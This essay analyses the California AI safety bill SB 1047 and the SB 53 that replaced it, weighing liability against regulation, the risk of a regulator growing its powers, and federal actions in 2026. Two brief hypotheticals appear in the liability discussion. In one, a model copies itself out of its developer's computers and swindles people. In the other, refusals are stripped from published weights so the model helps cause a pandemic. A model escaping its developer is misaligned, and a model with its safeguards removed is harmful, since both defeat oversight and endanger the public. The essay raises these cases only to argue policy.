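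The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was the clearest supporter among academics with popular blogs. His *In Support of SB 1047* rejected the complaint that California was rushing. He argued more from politics than economics. He told a commenter that Wiener had consulted the people affected and revised the bill at length, and that the legislature was unlikely to produce anything better but could always improve the law later.

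## Whether a duty of care fits free-market principles

Classical liberals, who want the government to protect people and their property and otherwise leave them alone, usually prefer liability to advance regulation. They would let a company build what it likes and make it pay for any harm it causes. SB 1047 combined the two approaches. Its duty of reasonable care was, as Mowshowitz pointed out, the default standard of the common law, but the bill would also have required plans, audits and reports from companies that had hurt nobody. Supporters and free-market opponents first disagree over whether protecting third parties justifies those extra duties.

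### Why market liberals prefer lawsuits

The economist Steven Shavell, who worked out much of the modern theory of accident law, assumes in *Liability for Accidents* (2008) that society wants to minimise the cost of precautions plus the expected harm. If a company spends x on precautions, and p(x) is then the probability of an accident that does harm h, this total is x + p(x)h.

Under strict liability, a company pays for all the harm it causes, so it will choose the right precautions without any official telling it to. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less than reasonable care. If the courts set that standard correctly, the company will meet it, because it owes nothing if it does.

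Market liberals like this system for several reasons. A company usually knows its own products better than an official does, and it can try something new without asking permission. Victims notice harm that an inspector might miss. The state also spends money only when something has gone wrong. But lawsuits are expensive. Shavell cites estimates that legal and other costs come to at least a dollar for every dollar that reaches a victim.

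Some market liberals distrust the courts almost as much as the regulators. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)*, Dean Ball called the twentieth-century expansion of American liability a failure, describing how vaccine makers left the market and towns removed diving boards from swimming pools. A San Francisco jury awarded $289 million to a groundskeeper who blamed the weedkiller Roundup for his cancer, although the Environmental Protection Agency considered the product an unlikely cause. Appeals reduced the award to $21 million. Ball did not mention that the World Health Organization's cancer agency had classed Roundup's main ingredient as probably carcinogenic, but his general complaint that juries are unpredictable and plaintiffs pursue whoever has the most money still holds.

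Classical liberals have not always opposed rules that apply before any harm occurs. Friedrich Hayek wrote in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) that the state could require special precautions with poisonous substances without damaging competition, provided that the benefits exceeded the costs.

### Nozick on risk without consent

Risk is a harder problem for libertarians who reason from rights than for economists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* explains that for Nozick, people have rights before any government exists, and these rights limit what anyone, including a government, may do to them. Murder plainly violates these rights, but it is less clear whether an act with a one-in-a-million chance of killing a stranger does.

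Nozick discussed which risks to prohibit in the fourth chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Almost everything people do puts others at some risk, so a ban on all risk would stop ordinary life. He considered a cut-off based on expected harm, the probability of an injury multiplied by its size. But he found no principled place to set it, because in the natural-rights tradition even the theft of a penny violates a right, which would make a consistent cut-off absurdly low.

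Nozick then compared three policies for risky acts. Society could ban them, permit them if the actor compensates the people actually hurt, or permit them if he compensates everyone he puts at risk. Ordinary liability follows the second policy, which depends on the actor being able to pay. Nozick asked how anyone could be free to impose risks on people he could never compensate, but he also thought a society that forbade every uninsured risk would hardly be free.

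Nozick tentatively argued that people may forbid an unusually dangerous act but must sometimes compensate the person they restrict. For example, an epileptic who is forbidden to drive should receive money for taxis. He limited this compensation to bans on common activities that are important in people's lives, intending to exclude acts such as forcing someone to play Russian roulette or using an exceptionally dangerous manufacturing process. Training a $100 million AI model is more like using that manufacturing process than like driving.

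By this reasoning, a libertarian could accept some restrictions on a developer before it hurts anyone. The victims of an engineered epidemic would not have agreed to the risk, and no payment could compensate the dead. But Nozick gave no figure for how probable a catastrophe must be to justify restrictions, so his argument leaves open whether the models of 2024 were dangerous enough.

Other libertarians reject Nozick's framework. According to Eric Mack, writing for Libertarianism.org, the anarchist economist Murray Rothbard told Nozick that even a minimal state must violate the rights it exists to protect. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State*, argues that Nozick's defence of the state fails at every step. A libertarian who agrees with Rothbard must reject both SB 1047 and the public courts and police that the free-market alternative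 relies on.

### When a company cannot pay

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) names four things that determine whether liability or regulation works better: who knows more about the risk, whether a company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run.

The case for relying on liability is mixed for frontier AI. Liability is favoured because developers know their models better than California does and because running an agency is costly. But a victim may struggle to prove which model helped an attacker, a problem SB 1047 tried to address by requiring developers to take reasonable care that harm could be traced to their models. The biggest problem with liability is that a catastrophe could cost far more than the developer owns.

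Lawyers call a defendant who cannot pay "judgment proof". Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. Liability for $100,000 deters him no more than liability for $30,000, so he will take too few precautions and may take up an activity he should have avoided entirely.

The same reasoning applies to a hypothetical AI company worth $10 billion, with a 1 percent chance of causing $500 billion in harm. The expected harm is $5 billion, but the company can lose only what it owns, so its expected liability is at most $0.1 billion. A $1 billion precaution that halved the risk would reduce the expected harm by $2.5 billion, but it would reduce the company's expected liability by at most $0.05 billion. A company that cared only about money would skip the precaution, even though society should want it.

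Shavell found that the problem is milder under negligence, because a careful company avoids liability entirely, while under strict liability care only makes liability less likely. In this example, the saving rises from $0.05 billion to $0.1 billion, still a tenth of the precaution's cost. The precaution would save the company more than it cost only if the company were worth more than $100 billion under negligence, or $200 billion under strict liability.

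The companies covered by SB 1047 differed widely in how much harm they could have paid for. In August 2024 the stock market valued Google's parent company at about $2 trillion, while investors had valued xAI at $24 billion that May. Lawsuits could therefore have deterred Google from causing $500 billion in harm much better than they could have deterred xAI. Even Google could not have paid for a pandemic that cost several trillion dollars. Conscience and reputation also restrain companies, but relying on them means relying on something other than liability.

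*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) finds that using both liability and regulation is generally better than using either alone, because regulators know too little and liability deters too weakly. SB 1047 used both, which is a point in its favour, though the theory does not show that California chose the right rules.

Ball later accepted much of this. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, published five months after the veto, he wrote that "liability alone only weakly incentivizes companies to mitigate against these tail risks", because managers tend not to think about such extreme losses. He suggested technical standards aimed at catastrophic risk, or a collective insurance scheme like the one for nuclear power. This is a large concession from the bill's most persistent critic, since it implies that punishing companies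 after the fact would not adequately address the harms the bill was about.

### Which provisions a market liberal could accept

A market liberal could consistently support some of the bill's provisions and oppose others. Several enforced or extended familiar forms of liability, while others prescribed in advance what developers had to do.

| Provision | Kind | Could a consistent market liberal accept it? |
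|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care, with damages for harm | Liability | Yes; most of it repeated negligence law |
| Punitive damages | Liability | Yes, for conscious disregard of other people's safety |
| Joint liability for affiliates structured to avoid paying | Liability | Yes; it stops a company from hiding its assets |
| Ban on contracts that shift liability | Liability | In part |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Advance regulation | Yes, if the danger is serious and a court decides |
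| Safety protocol, testing and incident reports | Advance regulation | Only if liability would deter too weakly |
| Yearly outside audits | Advance regulation | Only on the same condition, and preferably through an insurer |
| Customer checks at computing clusters | Advance regulation | Probably not |
| State board and plans for a public computing cluster | Government programme | No |

SB 1047's rule on contracts was less liberal than it looks. A customer's agreement with a developer should not take away the rights of people who never signed it, but the final text also voided any term that made the customer bear the developer's liability in exchange for using its products. A drug company, for example, could not have offered to cover the cost of accidents in return for a cheaper licence. Ball thinks such contracts are the best way for businesses to divide foreseeable risks, and the ban would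 have prevented some that harmed nobody.

The ban on dangerous releases is easier to defend, even though it applied before any harm occurred, because courts have long ordered people to stop activities that are about to injure their neighbours. The customer checks at computing clusters are the hardest to defend because they covered customers whom nobody suspected of anything.

Whether the bill fits free-market principles depends mainly on its protocols and audits. Someone who accepts Shavell's argument can defend them as a response to the company's inability to pay. Someone who thinks that a catastrophe is very unlikely, or that existing companies have enough at stake to be careful, will see them as paperwork. Both can be sincere market liberals. Ball came close to admitting this in Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended*, where he wrote that if models became dangerous enough, the amended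 bill would be "among the lightest touch ways of mitigating foreseeable harms". He did not believe that models were that dangerous, and he wanted policy to react to known facts.

California eventually enacted mainly the half of SB 1047 that market liberals find harder to accept. Newsom described SB 53 as "commonsense guardrails" in the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). The law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but contains no general duty of reasonable care. According to the California Assembly, lawmakers also cut its largest civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Developers may well find it cheaper to publish a plan than to be held liable for a disaster. If so, they have a commercial reason to avoid the liability that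 free-market theory recommends.

### Answering for other people's crimes

The opponents' strongest argument is that SB 1047 would have made developers responsible for other people's crimes. Ball asked readers to imagine a similar law that held computer makers responsible for any major harm done with a computer in 1984, when Apple launched the Macintosh. He was sure the computing industry would be worse today.

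The Macintosh comparison overstates the liability in the bill. Apple would have been liable only if it had failed to take reasonable care, and only for catastrophes that its computer caused or materially enabled. Ball replied that the standard was so unclear that it might work like strict liability in practice, because after a disaster a jury could always find one more precaution the developer should have taken. He had hoped that a plan as good as other developers' would protect a company from liability, but the final text made the plan only one factor among several.

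There are precedents both for and against liability for other people's misuse of a product. Someone who lends a car to a visibly drunk driver can be liable for the crash, but a law Congress passed in 2005 protects gun makers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their products. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes something closer to the gun makers' protection, with conditions. Government-authorised private bodies would certify developers who volunteer, and certified developers would be safe from lawsuits over misuse by customers.

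Ball would hold developers liable for their own mistakes. In Hyperdimensional's *Where We Are Headed, Part II*, he imagines xAI testing a model that copies itself out of the company's computers and starts swindling people, and he thinks xAI should pay. He and the bill's supporters therefore agree about liability for models that escape, and disagree mainly about models that criminals use.

The disagreement was sharper over open models. In the comments on Aaronson's post, Nick Moran objected that a developer had to guard against modified versions of its model that did not exist yet. The bill's limit on fine-tuning did not apply when someone combined the model with other software. For example, Moran said, an attacker might put a harmless coding model inside a search program to discover new cyberattacks. He did not see how any developer could test for that without keeping its weights private.

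Aaronson accepted that consequence. He imagined a model that could help anyone design a pandemic. Its developer trains it to refuse such requests and publishes the weights. A second person removes the refusals in a day, and a third uses the model to start a pandemic that kills ten million people. Only the third is a murderer, but Aaronson thought the other two were guilty of something like reckless endangerment. He wrote that if fear of liability stopped the developer from publishing the weights, the law would be working as intended.

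His example is persuasive because the developer already knows what the model can do and how easily someone could remove the safeguards, whereas Moran's developer knows neither. The reasonable care standard is supposed to separate the two cases, and most courts probably would have applied it that way, but a cautious company might not have wanted to risk a court deciding otherwise.

Aaronson also had an argument for people who thought the danger was imaginary. They "should for that very reason have no objection to a liability regime", he wrote, since it would have serious consequences only if there was serious harm. A simple calculation supports his argument, since a model with a one-in-a-million chance of causing $500 million in damage has expected damages of $500.

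A commenter called Neil replied that SB 1047 was more than a liability regime, because developers would have had to file their plans even if nothing ever went wrong, and the money spent on them would then have been wasted. Ball had argued in *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz* that courts settle the meaning of a vague law through litigation, which is slow and expensive and can bankrupt a young company even if it wins. The final bill reduced that danger by setting a $100 million threshold and letting only the attorney general enforce it, but it didn't reduce the cost of preparing for litigation. Aaronson's argument therefore holds for the duty to pay damages but not for the protocols and audits.

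Neil also argued that the plans could make AI less safe. A developer's best defence in court would be that it had done what everyone else did, so all developers would copy the same plan and, if it had a flaw, fail in the same way. The risk is real, but it also exists in ordinary negligence law, where courts consider an industry's customs but don't have to accept them. In 1932, an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying working radios, although few tugs had them. Under SB 1047, courts would also have compared developers' plans, which would have given companies some reason to improve on the common one.

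### Weil's stricter alternative

Weil, the lawyer who wanted strict liability added to the bill, agreed with Ball that nobody yet knew how to make these models safe. Ball concluded that the state should not enforce standards that did not exist, while Weil concluded that developers should pay for the harm whether or not they had met a standard. Without strict liability, Weil argued, developers would focus on meeting formal requirements, and the attorney general could hardly prove that they should have used a safety method nobody had invented.

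Courts already apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting and crop dusting. To qualify, an activity must be uncommon and remain highly dangerous even when everyone takes care. Weil argued that training the largest models met both conditions.

The Yale law professor Ramakrishnan defends negligence instead, partly because it better accounts for the benefits that a risky activity brings to outsiders. Suppose a freely available model is worth $10 billion to the public, earns its developer $1 billion and causes $2 billion in expected harm. Society gains from it, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would lose $1 billion and so wouldn't release it. Weil replies to worries about innovation that a model worth more than the harm it does should be profitable. This assumes that the developer can collect most of that value, which developers of open models usually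 can't do.

Strict liability also does not work when a company cannot pay the damages. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil explained that damages for killing a million people would exceed both the company's assets and any plausible insurance. Like Robin Hanson, he therefore wanted courts to award punitive damages for smaller accidents, in proportion to the catastrophe that might have happened. SB 1047 allowed punitive damages but did not direct courts to use them this way. It relied on California's general rule, which requires clear evidence of malice, fraud or oppression, so a merely careless developer would not have paid them.

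Punitive damages, like ordinary damages, are limited by what the company can pay. The $10 billion company in the earlier example has a 1 percent chance of causing $490 billion of harm beyond what it can pay, an expected $4.9 billion. If it also had a 10 percent chance of a smaller accident, the punitive award for that accident would have to be $49 billion to make up for this expected harm, almost five times what the company owns. The company could pay a large enough award only if the smaller accident had at least about a 49 percent chance of happening. The Supreme Court has also held that the Constitution rarely permits punitive damages ten or more times the victim's actual loss, although judges may consider the harm that was likely to result.

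Weil (2024) says in *The limits of liability* that liability deals poorly with public goods, which benefit everyone, including people who don't pay for them. One example is safety research that any company can copy.

He also wanted compulsory insurance requirements that increased with a model's dangerous abilities. A reckless developer would then have to convince an insurer before releasing a model, which many market liberals would prefer to convincing an official. Shavell's 1986 analysis supports this only if insurers can see how careful their customers are and so charge careless companies more. Otherwise, a fully insured company has little reason to be careful, and compulsory insurance makes the problem worse. An insurer of frontier models would need to read the developer's safety plan, see its test results and have someone check both. SB 1047 would have made developers produce most of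 that information.

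## Whether a narrow law would have stayed narrow, and whether blocking it invited heavier rules

Free-market opponents of SB 1047 expected officials to expand the law over time, a concern that even a developer who accepted the bill as written could have shared. Supporters also feared heavy regulation, but they thought it would come if California had no law in place when something went wrong. Events since the veto offer some evidence on both forecasts.

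### Ball's idle regulator

Dean Ball set out the opponents' fear most fully in Hyperdimensional's *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, which he wrote while the bill still included the Frontier Model Division. He objected to any agency that regulates AI models instead of what people do with them, however well the law is drafted. He assumed that over the next ten or twenty years AI will threaten the income of politically powerful groups, such as doctors, lawyers and teachers. He also assumed that regulators feel pressure from those groups and from the politicians who depend on them.

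Ball then asked readers to imagine working at the new office. If criminals were using AI to build biological weapons and launch $500 million cyberattacks, the FBI would step in, and the office might have less to do than expected. If no such attacks came, its staff would have almost nothing to do except receive and file safety certificates, which was the office's official job, and they would want to prove their worth.

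Suppose parents start to leave the public schools and have AI teach their children at home. The teachers' unions, among the most powerful political forces in California, treat this as an emergency, and legislators turn to the one office that understands frontier models. The office has no authority over education, but the models doing the teaching are probably the same general-purpose models whose safety certificates it has on file. An official rereads the certificates, decides their assurances are weak, and demands the company's internal records. A lawsuit may follow. At the next session, legislators reward the office with more staff and wider powers.

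The June version of the bill made the law easier to widen because it let the Division change the computing threshold for fine-tuned models at will, with no minimum cost. Ball saw nothing to stop the Division from setting a separate, very low threshold for models used in schools or law firms.

The story is invented, but something similar has happened in California. One of Ball's readers on Hyperdimensional cited the state's environmental review law, which people have used to sue over noise from college students by treating it as pollution. Ball agreed and added that such problems get worse when the thing being regulated has more general uses.

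Mowshowitz attributed a similar warning to Tyler Cowen, the economist who had publicised Ball's criticisms. In Mowshowitz's paraphrase, people who create regulators should expect them to "go looking for things to regulate". That version of the warning does not depend on pressure from an outside group such as a teachers' union. Ball and Cowen worried about the regulators a new law would employ, whereas the worry Scott Alexander took from Richard Hanania was about how courts and cautious employers would treat vague wording.

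Another reader objected that technology companies also have lobbyists, who would press the office to do nothing. Ball conceded that this was quite likely, since developers' fees would have paid the office's staff, and he considered it an equally serious danger. The two kinds of pressure might not cancel out, because an office could protect teachers from AI and large developers from new competitors at the same time.

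Ball also objected to making policy from predictions. "I believe public policy should react to known facts", he wrote on Hyperdimensional after the August amendments, and he ruled out relying on anyone's guesses, including Cowen's, Mowshowitz's and his own. He counted the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's warnings as a kind of evidence, but not nearly enough. He promised to change his views if new evidence showed that models were becoming dangerous. The two arguments support each other, since the regulator in his scenario looks for other things to do only because the dangers it was meant to police never appear.

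### What the supporters answered

Mowshowitz thought the August amendments had resolved most concerns about the law expanding. Only a new law could lower the $100 million threshold, and a fixed $10 million threshold now protected companies that fine-tuned models. The amendments also removed the Frontier Model Division, so he listed the argument that it would overreach as "moot", though he granted that some worry about regulation growing over time is always justified.

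Ball replied that the Division survived "in all but name" as the Board of Frontier Models, whose safety guidelines would become rules in practice whether or not they had legal force. He was partly right, since the final text left guidance and audit standards to state officials who answered to the governor. But he had told a reader that narrow interventions were best left to the attorney general, and that he objected to hiring staff whose only job would be to regulate advanced AI. The final bill gave enforcement to the attorney general, whose job covers much more than AI.

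The remaining risk lay more in official guidance than in the courts, as an exchange under Mowshowitz's August guide shows. A commenter imagined Newsom seeing a fake image made by Grok, xAI's model, and ordering the attorney general to shut Grok down. The commenter thought the bill's last category of critical harm, "other grave harms to public safety", could be stretched to cover misinformation. Someone else was confident that the courts would apply the law as written and offered to bet on it. The commenter then proposed betting instead that the state would issue guidance on misinformation, a much weaker claim. A court would have had trouble finding that a fake picture was as grave as a mass-casualty attack. Officials would have had more freedom in writing guidance, and a cautious company might have followed it even if a court would not have enforced it.

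Ball and Mowshowitz had argued about official discretion since February. Mowshowitz had replied to one of Ball's early attacks that nobody enforces every law to the letter. Ball responded in *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz* that once officials enforce a law selectively, everything depends on who they are and which political pressures influence them. He added that federal agencies under both parties had spent two decades interpreting old statutes as broadly as they could. Ball did support some rules, and in the same post he mentioned that he had proposed reporting requirements for frontier models and mandatory safety standards for models used in particular industries.

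The supporters' other reply was Mowshowitz's warning that if a disaster happened before any rules were in place, much harsher ones would follow. One of Ball's readers made the same point about smaller events, such as a scandal over a teacher who used AI to cover up a crime, or over an altered model that produced racist abuse. The reader argued that an existing office would adjust a little to look useful, but without one, politicians would panic and write a new law under the same bad incentives. Ball called this a reasonable concern, but thought that industry could reduce the risks with far fewer drawbacks than a permanent agency.

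He also told a reader that if catastrophic risks did appear, the politics of AI would change and a federal agency would probably get new powers. Both men expected more regulation once the danger was plain, but they disagreed about whether an earlier, lighter law would limit that later regulation. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post about the veto gave one reason to doubt that it would. A new fire code for restaurants is easy to pass when the law already defines a restaurant, and SB 1047 would have given California definitions of frontier models and computing thresholds on which later laws could build.

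### Two forecasts after the veto

The day after the veto, Ball called Newsom wise but warned about what might come next. In Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?*, he noted that Newsom, by his own count, had signed 17 other AI bills from the same session. He predicted pressure for "use-based" regulation, which governs each business that uses AI instead of the companies that build it. Such laws often apply only to "high-stakes" uses, but he thought that category would come to include nearly everything of value. Officials already count casinos and ballparks as critical infrastructure, and would-be California state contractors had to document all their uses of generative AI.

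The same fear led Ball to warn of an "unholy alliance" between the safety movement, unions and campaigners against misinformation. If they joined in a single large bill, he expected rules for AI in every trade where people felt threatened by it. Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, had already recruited more than a hundred members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, some of whom did not believe in catastrophic risk. Ball thought they supported the bill because they disliked AI. He suggested that supporters instead take up audits, whistleblower protection or transparency one at a time.

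Mowshowitz agreed with him almost completely. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, he accepted that supporters might have to trade votes on issues such as deepfakes, but said they must never back a bill because it was destructive. He called the opponents' enthusiasm for use-based rules potentially "one of the biggest regulatory own goals in history". Techdirt's *Gavin Newsom Vetoes Terrible AI Bill 1047, But Brace For Something Worse*, by a critic who was glad to see the bill fail, gave the same warning in its headline.

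Mowshowitz made two predictions that have fared differently. He wrote that SB 1047 was probably the lightest bill anyone would ever get, and that things would "get ugly" if California did not return to regulating frontier models. He acknowledged that a better bill of that kind was possible in theory.

### A lighter law in California

California took up legislation on frontier models again within a year. In June 2025 the working group that Newsom had convened recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and Wiener wrote SB 53 to put those recommendations into law, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. The center's political arm had sponsored SB 1047, and the newsletter called SB 53 that bill's "weaker sequel".

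| | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply to | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Developers of models above 10^26 operations with revenue above $500 million |
| General duty of care | Yes | No |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes |
| Yearly outside audit | From 2026 | No |
| Customer checks at computing clusters | Yes | No |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days in most cases |
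| Civil penalties | 10 to 30 percent of training compute cost, only after harm or an imminent threat | Up to $1 million per violation, with no harm needed |
| Who can change the thresholds | A state agency, for operations only | The legislature |

SB 53 is heavier than SB 1047 in one row of the table. Both laws require a published plan, but under SB 53 a large developer that fails to publish its plan, or breaks it, risks a fine even if nobody is hurt. SB 53 is lighter in the other rows. Its revenue threshold, which MultiState (2025) gives as $500 million, spares a new company that spends heavily on one model but has few customers.

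The last row is directly relevant to Ball's fear of a growing regulator. Early drafts of SB 53 let the attorney general rewrite the law's definitions. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, the final version removed that power, and the state's Department of Technology can now only recommend changes for the legislature to make. A department that wants to regulate AI in schools will have to persuade lawmakers to pass a statute authorizing it.

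The Reason Foundation, a free-market opponent of SB 1047, called SB 53 "already a better first step" than its "heavy-handed" predecessor in *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, though it thought the law's value would depend on how the state carried it out. Industry also objected less to SB 53. Wiener wrote to Google, Meta and OpenAI in July 2025 asking for comments, according to Project Liberty's *The AI safety law that Big Tech supported*, and most companies stayed neutral.

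If Newsom had signed SB 1047, there would have been no working group to recommend something milder and no reason to write SB 53. Mowshowitz was wrong that no lighter bill would come, and the opponents who wanted a veto got a law they liked better. The supporters also deserve some credit for SB 53, since their campaign forced Newsom to offer an alternative.

The use-based laws that both men feared have also multiplied, but the veto explains little of that. Colorado passed its law on AI in hiring and lending in May 2024, four months before Newsom's decision, and Newsom signed his 17 other bills before he vetoed SB 1047. By August 2025, legislators had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills that year, by Ball's count in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What's Up With the States?* (2025). Ball attributed this to an urge "to do something about AI". SB 1047 would not have satisfied that urge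 in Illinois or Nevada, which both barred chatbots from providing therapy.

### What Ball thinks now

Ball joined the Trump White House in 2025, was the main staff writer of its AI Action Plan, and left after five months. That summer he estimated about a 75 percent chance that Newsom would sign SB 53 by the end of September, according to Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass*. Newsom signed it on 29 September, and by then Ball supported it.

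Ball explained the change in an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He said that by the end of the fight over SB 1047 he was only "moderately opposed" and could see a plausible case for the bill. He still thought its liability provisions were premature and disliked the computing threshold, which SB 53 kept "despite my best efforts". About a month after the August amendments, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. Ball concluded that machines would soon surpass people at coding or mathematics, and that the risks might arrive sooner than he had thought. He had also come to understand the bill's supporters better.

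Ball praised the veto of SB 1047 on 30 September 2024, 18 days after OpenAI released o1-preview. By his account, that model changed his mind about regulation, but it did not change his mind about the bill. This is consistent with his earlier view, because he had always complained that SB 1047 tried to do too much at once, and a narrower bill would not have had that fault. His later support for SB 53 was therefore not an admission that he should have supported SB 1047.

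He doesn't regret the result either. "We didn't lose that much", he said, since no catastrophe had occurred that SB 1047 would have prevented. That is true, but protection against a rare disaster can be worth having even when the disaster doesn't happen. The year without a law also had consequences short of catastrophe, such as xAI's late safety framework.

In the interview, Ball refined his rule about known facts. He thinks a democratic government should mostly react, except when people can define a threat exactly. Quantum computers, for example, will almost certainly break today's encryption, so governments are right to replace it now. Most questions about AI are less settled. Future models might remember more because developers give them more text to work with, in which case the present rules may be enough, or they might learn by continually changing their own weights, which would pose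 different risks. Ball did not want a law based on the wrong guess.

In practice, Ball's standard is closer to the supporters' than it sounds. He was persuaded by a jump in ability, not by an injury. He also mocked relying on punishment afterwards: "the terrorist is liable for the pandemic, and I look forward to suing them." Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, raised the usual objection to waiting, that the rules may arrive too late. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, nearly sixteen months after o1-preview. By Ball's later estimate, developers were by then releasing new models every three or four months, so California took four or five generations of models to respond to the evidence that had persuaded him.

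He still makes the argument about idle regulators. He told Wiblin that an agency overseeing the frontier companies would still be "a very dangerous thing", because teachers, actors and therapists would try to use it for their own purposes. But he no longer confidently predicted that they would succeed, and he was surprised at how healthy the politics of AI had been.

By February 2026 Ball had found a gap in SB 53. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, he pointed out that developers must now publish safety plans and follow them, but nobody checks whether they do. He compared this to a law requiring Walmart to publish its accounts in a world without auditors. Within a day of OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a campaign group called The Midas Project had accused the company of breaking SB 53 and owing millions in fines. Ball declined to judge the accusation because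 he was advising an organisation studying the law, but it bothered him that people could only argue about it online.

SB 1047 would have required audits from January 2026. In August 2024 Ball wrote that audits might be a good idea in the long run, but that the federal government should handle them. He still thinks California was right to remove them from early drafts of SB 53, because nobody had settled who would do the auditing. He now wants independent private bodies to verify developers' claims under federal oversight, and expects the time to be right within a year or two. He has an interest in the idea, since he advises several organisations in the field and holds a small stake in an AI insurance company. He and the bill's supporters now disagree about audits mainly over who should run them and when.

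### New York and pre-emption

New York's RAISE Act, which Ball calls "very-similar" to SB 53, is a better test of his fear than anything in California. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025. Both laws make large developers publish safety plans and report incidents, but the RAISE Act also creates an office to oversee them inside the state's Department of Financial Services. This is roughly what Ball warned against, in a state with strong teachers' unions, but the office is too new to show whether he was right.

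The veto probably affected the content of New York's law more than whether it passed. The law's sponsors wanted a frontier safety law in any case, but Hochul had SB 53 to copy. If California had enacted SB 1047 instead, New York might have copied its duty of care and audit requirements.

Congress can keep state laws from growing by overriding them, which lawyers call pre-emption. Ball and the law professor Alan Rozenshtein proposed in 2024 that Congress bar states from regulating AI models. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on most state AI rules, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. By June 2026, according to Pillsbury (2026), the Justice Department had joined xAI's suit against Colorado, and members of both parties had drafted a bill to pre-empt some state laws temporarily.

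Ball told 80,000 Hours that he now wanted pre-emption much more to block rules that protect particular occupations than to block laws like SB 53. With a thousand state bills a year, the campaign for pre-emption would have continued without the veto. If anything, SB 1047 would have helped that campaign, because a single state would have been setting a standard of care for the whole industry.

### Washington in 2026

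The heaviest intervention so far came from the federal government, under a president who had promised to free the industry from regulation. It began in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its new model Mythos was exceptionally good at hacking. The White House then drafted an executive order, which Trump was due to sign on 21 May. He refused hours beforehand, reportedly because his former AI adviser David Sacks objected (BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026).

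Trump signed a milder version on 2 June. It asked agencies to design a voluntary arrangement for developers to show the government their models up to 30 days before release. It disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" (quoted in Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*). The order also told the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026), which is what SB 1047's free-market opponents had recommended. Kristian Stout, of the market-minded International Center for Law & Economics, welcomed the order but warned in *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) that the voluntary review could turn into gatekeeping.

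Ten days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter barring any foreign national from using Mythos 5 or its consumer version, Fable 5. The ban relied on export controls, which normally govern the sale of sensitive goods abroad. *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* (Froman, 2026) notes that it extended to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not tell its users' nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. They stayed off for 18 days, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Foreign Policy In Focus) reports that the government relented after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards.

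In some respects the ban went well beyond SB 1047. Under the bill, California's attorney general would have had to persuade a court that a model posed an unreasonable risk, whereas the Commerce Department needed only to send a letter and had published no standard that Anthropic could have met in advance. But the ban was short, covered two models, and imposed no paperwork on anyone else.

R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of 'ad hoc' AI regulation* (2026) reports that Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, who had both opposed SB 1047, called the dispute "no surprise" but objected to the government's escalation. Thierer works on technology policy at the free-market institute.

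The evidence that the veto's supporters brought the export controls on themselves is poor. Washington's power over exports did not depend on anything California did. An official quoted by Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, blamed the way Anthropic had responded to concerns about Fable 5's vulnerabilities. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) reports that the company had already given the government early access to the model and helped it reduce the risks, so a protocol filed in Sacramento probably would not have reassured anyone. California's frontier safety law, SB 53, had also been in force for more than five months by then, and it did not prevent the controls.

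That fits poorly with the supporters' theory that a light law prevents a heavy one. Rasser's title suggests a better version of the theory, that Washington had no options between doing nothing and a shutdown. A federal law with graduated powers might have helped, but no state could have passed one. Mowshowitz was right that frightened governments improvise, although in this case they did so without a disaster.

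Ball's record is also mixed. He had predicted that Washington would take charge once the danger looked real, and he had complained for years about agencies that stretch old statutes. Both fit what happened in June. But he had described a regulator with nothing to do, and a Frontier Model Division would have had plenty of work by the spring of 2026. The lack of a specialised regulator also didn't protect anyone, because officials found an existing power to use. In October Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said that export controls could keep the AI companies in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). Ball had feared that officials would use a safety power for other purposes, and a trade power gives them at least as much room to do that.

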